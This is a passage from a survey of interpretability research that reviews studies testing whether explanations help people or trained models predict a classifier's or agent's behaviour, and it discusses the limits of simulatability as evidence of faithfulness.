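The studies used two kinds of test. In *forward simulation*, people predict the model's output on new inputs. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input and the model's output, then predict what the model will do when someone edits the input.

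Some recent studies test people on the same decisions they explain. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), for example, participants guessed a bird classifier's decisions from explanations of those decisions. This measures how clearly an explanation conveys one decision, not whether people can predict the classifier's other decisions.

### Questions about an extracted tree

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) tested whether people can understand a tree extracted from a black box. Their teacher was a random forest that predicted which patients were at high risk of diabetes. They fitted a 31-node tree to the forest and, for comparison, a *rule list*, a series of if-then rules applied in order. They then asked 46 graduate students with a machine learning background five questions about each model.

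The students answered more accurately about the tree, although it was much larger. One question about the rule list required them to see that only its first three lines applied to patients taking arthritis medication, and 65% got it right, compared with 91% on the corresponding question about the tree.

These figures show how well people can read the student, because the questions were of the form "According to the decision tree, are these patients at a high risk?" Nobody had to predict the random forest. Bastani and colleagues checked separately whether the correct answers about each student were true of the forest. They could check four answers for each student. All four were true of the forest for the tree, and three were for the rule list, but four answers are too few to show which student matches the forest better.

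The tree did reveal an odd pattern in the forest's predictions. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree rated those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk, and the researchers confirmed that the forest did the same. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on preventing diabetes. If the physician was right, anyone using the forest to decide who needs preventive care would overlook patients because they were already receiving it.

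### Which explanations helped

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions. One neural network classified people's incomes from census records, and another classified film reviews as positive or negative. The students received one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME's list of weighted features
- Anchor, a short rule that nearly guarantees the prediction for similar inputs
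- a prototype, meaning a similar past case
- a path of small edits that ends by changing the prediction
- a combination of all four

In the forward test, students studied 16 decisions and then made predictions about new cases. They then saw the same 16 decisions with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns of results split the responses by type of data, and the last two split the same responses by type of test.

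| Explanation | Census records | Film reviews | Forward | Counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy before | 70.7% | 62.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +11.25 | +0.99 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +5.01 | +1.71 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +1.68 | +3.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Path of edits | +5.27 | −1.93 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Combination | +0.33 | +3.80 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only two changes were statistically significant: the one from LIME on census records and the one from the prototype in counterfactual tests. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result. LIME's true effect on census records could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points, and the study could easily have missed real effects of five points elsewhere.

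The prototype result is also less relevant to explaining an existing system, because the method replaces the network's last layer with one that compares cases. These students were therefore predicting a model built to be explained.

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but the students were also seeing the examples a second time. Practice could account for some of the gains, though probably not much, since several of the changes were close to zero or negative.

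An accurate explanation can fail to help people predict a network's output. For example, a network rated the film review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others, so the rule no longer applied and people could not use it to predict that the rating would flip. After seeing explanations of various kinds, people predicted the new rating correctly in only 7 of 13 responses.

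The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The combination was among the highest rated, although it barely changed accuracy on census records. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. For film reviews, they estimated that a rating one point higher went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that a student model with high fidelity can omit the features that matter and so lead people to trust its teacher when they shouldn't.

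Some students said they had trouble remembering the examples when they came to predict. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) alternates examples with tests to address this. It also describes an earlier study of a model that answers questions about pictures, in which highlighting parts of the picture did not help people predict the model's answers.

### Learning an agent's goal from examples

People who watch an agent often guess its goal and use the guess to predict what it will do next. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) asked which examples of a self-driving car's behaviour would best help people do this. Cautious and aggressive cars look the same when driving alone on a motorway, but seeing a car cut in front of another reveals a lot about its priorities.

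The simulated car's reward was a weighted sum of five features, including its distance from another car and how sharply it turned. Huang and colleagues searched over 21,216 traffic situations for the ones that maximise

P(R* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ),

where R* is the car's true reward function and ξ₁ to ξₙ are the paths it takes in the chosen situations. This is the probability that a viewer would give to the true reward after watching those paths, so it depends on how the viewer reasons.

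A viewer who did exact IRL would reject every reward function under which the observed path was not the very best one. One example was enough for such a viewer, because every rival reward function that the researchers considered led to a slightly different path. Real people can't see such small differences. Huang and colleagues therefore also modelled viewers who reject a reward function R only if

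d(path that R would produce, observed path) > τ,

where d is the average distance between the two paths and τ is how large a gap the viewer overlooks. They tried four other approximate models too, including one based on the same exponential formula as maximum entropy IRL.

The study recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person watched the examples chosen for one type of viewer, then picked which of four paths the car would take in each of six new situations. They also rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 7, and this rating was their score if the choice was correct, or was subtracted if it was wrong.

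Examples chosen with the tolerance τ led to higher scores than the single example chosen for exact IRL (p = 0.025; chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 40). However, Huang and colleagues picked this model for the comparison because it had done best of the five, which makes the result look stronger than it is. In a follow-up study, its examples did not do significantly better than a typical random set (p = 0.23).

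People made a consistent mistake that helps to explain this. Those who had seen the car merge behind another car but never in front tended to expect it always to merge behind, and they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. When Huang and colleagues added examples until every type of manoeuvre appeared, the chosen examples beat random ones, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), with no correction for multiple comparisons.

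Someone who had worked out how the car weighs safety against speed would be less likely to make that mistake, so the participants seem partly to have copied what they saw. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) tested this possibility with 147 people in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. The researchers chose some sets of examples for a viewer who infers rewards and others for a viewer who imitates, which means expecting the agent to do whatever it did in similar situations.

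In one task, an agent used six measurements to choose drug treatments for simulated HIV patients. The study disguised the names of the disease and drugs. In the other task, an agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles with different rewards. Participants studied the examples and predicted nine further actions, then described how they had made their predictions.

| | Treatment task | Grid task |
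| --- | --- | --- |
| Described imitating | 78% | 15% |
| Described inferring rewards | One person | 27% |
| Accuracy with examples for imitators | 45% | 38% |
| Accuracy with examples for reward inference | 33% | 37% |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 25% | 20% |

In the treatment task, nearly everyone imitated, and examples chosen for imitators worked clearly better. In the grid task, the type of example made no difference, but people who described inferring rewards were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitating. This doesn't show that inferring rewards caused the better predictions, because people who had spotted the agent's goal would naturally describe it afterwards.

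Lage and colleagues suspect that people imitate when a task is unfamiliar. If so, an inferred reward function may be least helpful to people who know least about the system's surroundings, since they can't work out which actions would earn the reward. Some participants in the grid task thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only tile colour mattered.

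Later work pays more attention to what viewers already expect. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) chooses demonstrations by modelling what a person would have expected a robot to do instead, such as taking a detour around mud. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) uses Bayesian inference to choose examples and criticises some earlier methods for ignoring the viewer's existing beliefs.

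### Trained models in place of people

Studies with people are expensive and usually small, so many researchers use a model as the learner. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, train one student on a teacher's outputs alone and another on the same outputs with explanations. The value of the explanations is

A(student trained with explanations) − A(student trained without),

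where A is the share of new inputs on which the student matches the teacher. Neither student sees explanations of the new inputs, so an explanation can't score well just by revealing the teacher's answer.

Their main teacher classified film reviews, and each explanation highlighted the 10% of words that supposedly mattered most. To check that the method was hard to cheat, they included a trivial code that highlighted the first 10% of words when the verdict was positive and the next 10% when it was negative. The table gives A for a student like the teacher and for an older, simpler type of network.

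| Highlighted words | Similar student, 1,000 reviews | Simpler student, 4,000 reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.5% | 71.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| Trivial code | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 77.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 78.8% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 78.1% |

Integrated gradients, which add up the output's slopes as the input changes, and attention, which uses the teacher's own attention weights, did best overall. The trivial code hurt the similar student badly, as it should. But random words and the trivial code seemed to help the simpler student with 4,000 reviews, though neither gain was statistically significant. Part of the simpler student's gain may come from training on a second task, regardless of what the explanations contain.

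Pruthi and colleagues then tried a similar test on 30 people, using reviews, half of which the teacher had misclassified. People who had seen random highlights matched the teacher 75% of the time, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME. The differences were not significant, so the study doesn't show that random highlights are better. It also doesn't support the ranking that the trained students produced.

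A trained student doesn't have many of the difficulties that people have in using explanations. It can learn from thousands of examples, while Hase and Bansal's participants had 16 and struggled to remember them. It has no preconceptions about film reviews unless it acquired them in earlier training, and it can adjust to a thousand small weights that no person would notice.

Evidence is mixed on whether models that stand in for people agree with people or with one another. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compared simple trained models with people on three tasks, including Hase and Bansal's, and reports that the models did relatively well with explanations that helped people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared scores from student models, trained using Pruthi and colleagues' method, with scores from a language-model judge. The two sets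 of scores were weakly or negatively correlated for explanations that put important words into a template.

Researchers still use the approach, and *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) extends it to translation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) omits its main safeguard by giving the stand-in explanations of the test cases too, so a high score could come from explanations that reveal the answer.

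A language model can also take the person's place, given only a prompt and no extra training. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) replicated an earlier benchmark of this kind and extended it to more types of explanation. The methods ranked in broadly the same order as before, but the explanations made little difference to the predictions.

On several data sets, a language model that saw only the task and the names of the classes matched the teacher more than 70% of the time. The teacher was wrong on half the test cases, so a model that was always right would have matched it 50% of the time. The language model must therefore have made at least 40% of the teacher's mistakes without seeing any of the teacher's decisions, probably because some texts mislead most classifiers in the same way.

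In one comparison, the content of the explanation made little difference. For a teacher that guessed people's professions, one method linked "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another treated "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against it. Both led to an average score of 71.2% on dentists, physicians and surgeons. Instructing the language model to imitate the teacher generally lowered its scores.

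The earlier benchmark had tried to prevent such shortcuts by renaming the classes "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only gave the classes' real names, such as "surgeon" for Class_0. It beat every genuine explanation method, though it contained nothing about how the teacher decides. They recommend including an empty explanation like this in every such test and using more cases that the teacher gets wrong.

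### Contrasting trajectories

A reward function can be a neural network that nobody can read. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains such a function by showing two short trajectories that start in the same state, with the average reward of each. For example, a car might receive 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane. A viewer could guess that the reward function penalises swerving.

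One study used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a reward function for an agent that rescues people from a burning building, then searched for informative pairs of trajectories. Among other criteria, the search favoured pairs with very different rewards but similar paths. To measure what a viewer could learn, the study trained a small neural network on 800 pairs and tested it on predicting the rewards of new trajectories. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the true values. The network learned much more from pairs chosen by the best search method than from random pairs.

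Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test people. The network they used as a stand-in also received 46 ready-made features of each trajectory, such as how long the agent spent using an item, which a person would have to notice unaided. Short trajectories hardly helped the network, but they might help people, who can compare only a few things at once.

A viewer who learned to predict these rewards perfectly would understand the inferred reward function but might not understand the agent. Because of potential shaping, two reward functions that explain the agent equally well could produce different contrasts.

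*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) uses explanations to choose between reward functions that fit the same data. In its example, a car has always stopped for people walking dogs and has never encountered a dog on its own. The car may have learned to stop only for pedestrians, or for both pedestrians and dogs. If an explanation of the reward in a familiar scene gives "dogs" little weight, a tester can predict that the car may not stop for a stray dog. Mahmud and colleagues assume that the tester can recognise the right reasons, so their method depends on human judgement that the studies above found unreliable.

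### Better prediction as evidence of faithfulness

A person who learns to predict a system is in effect a student model of it, so her score is a fidelity score and has the same limits as any other fidelity score. For example, a loan officer who learned from the income student would do well in a forward test on ordinary applicants.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) cites the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness, in which the predictor is a person or a language model. That view would be reasonable if a faithful explanation only had to carry information about the system's outputs, but it is too lenient if the explanation must also give the right reasons, because the loan officer's correct predictions would count in favour of a false explanation.

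Pruthi and colleagues' results suggest that a method can be better than others at finding words that affect the teacher, yet less helpful to students. When they deleted the words that LIME had highlighted, the teacher's output changed by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.28 for attention and 0.04 for random words. This was the largest change for any of the methods, but LIME was among the least helpful to students. They suspect that the deletion test favours LIME because it learns from texts with missing words.

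Counterfactual tests provide better evidence than forward tests if the edits vary the reason the explanation gives separately from other possible reasons. For example, the loan officer would fail a test that raised applicants' incomes and left their postcodes alone. An explanation that still gave correct predictions after many such edits would probably be right about which facts the network uses, but it might still be wrong about how the network combines them.

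If an explanation doesn't help people predict a system, that is not good evidence that the explanation is false. For example, a full list of a network's weights and the operations it performs would be perfectly faithful, but hardly anyone could use it to predict a single loan decision.
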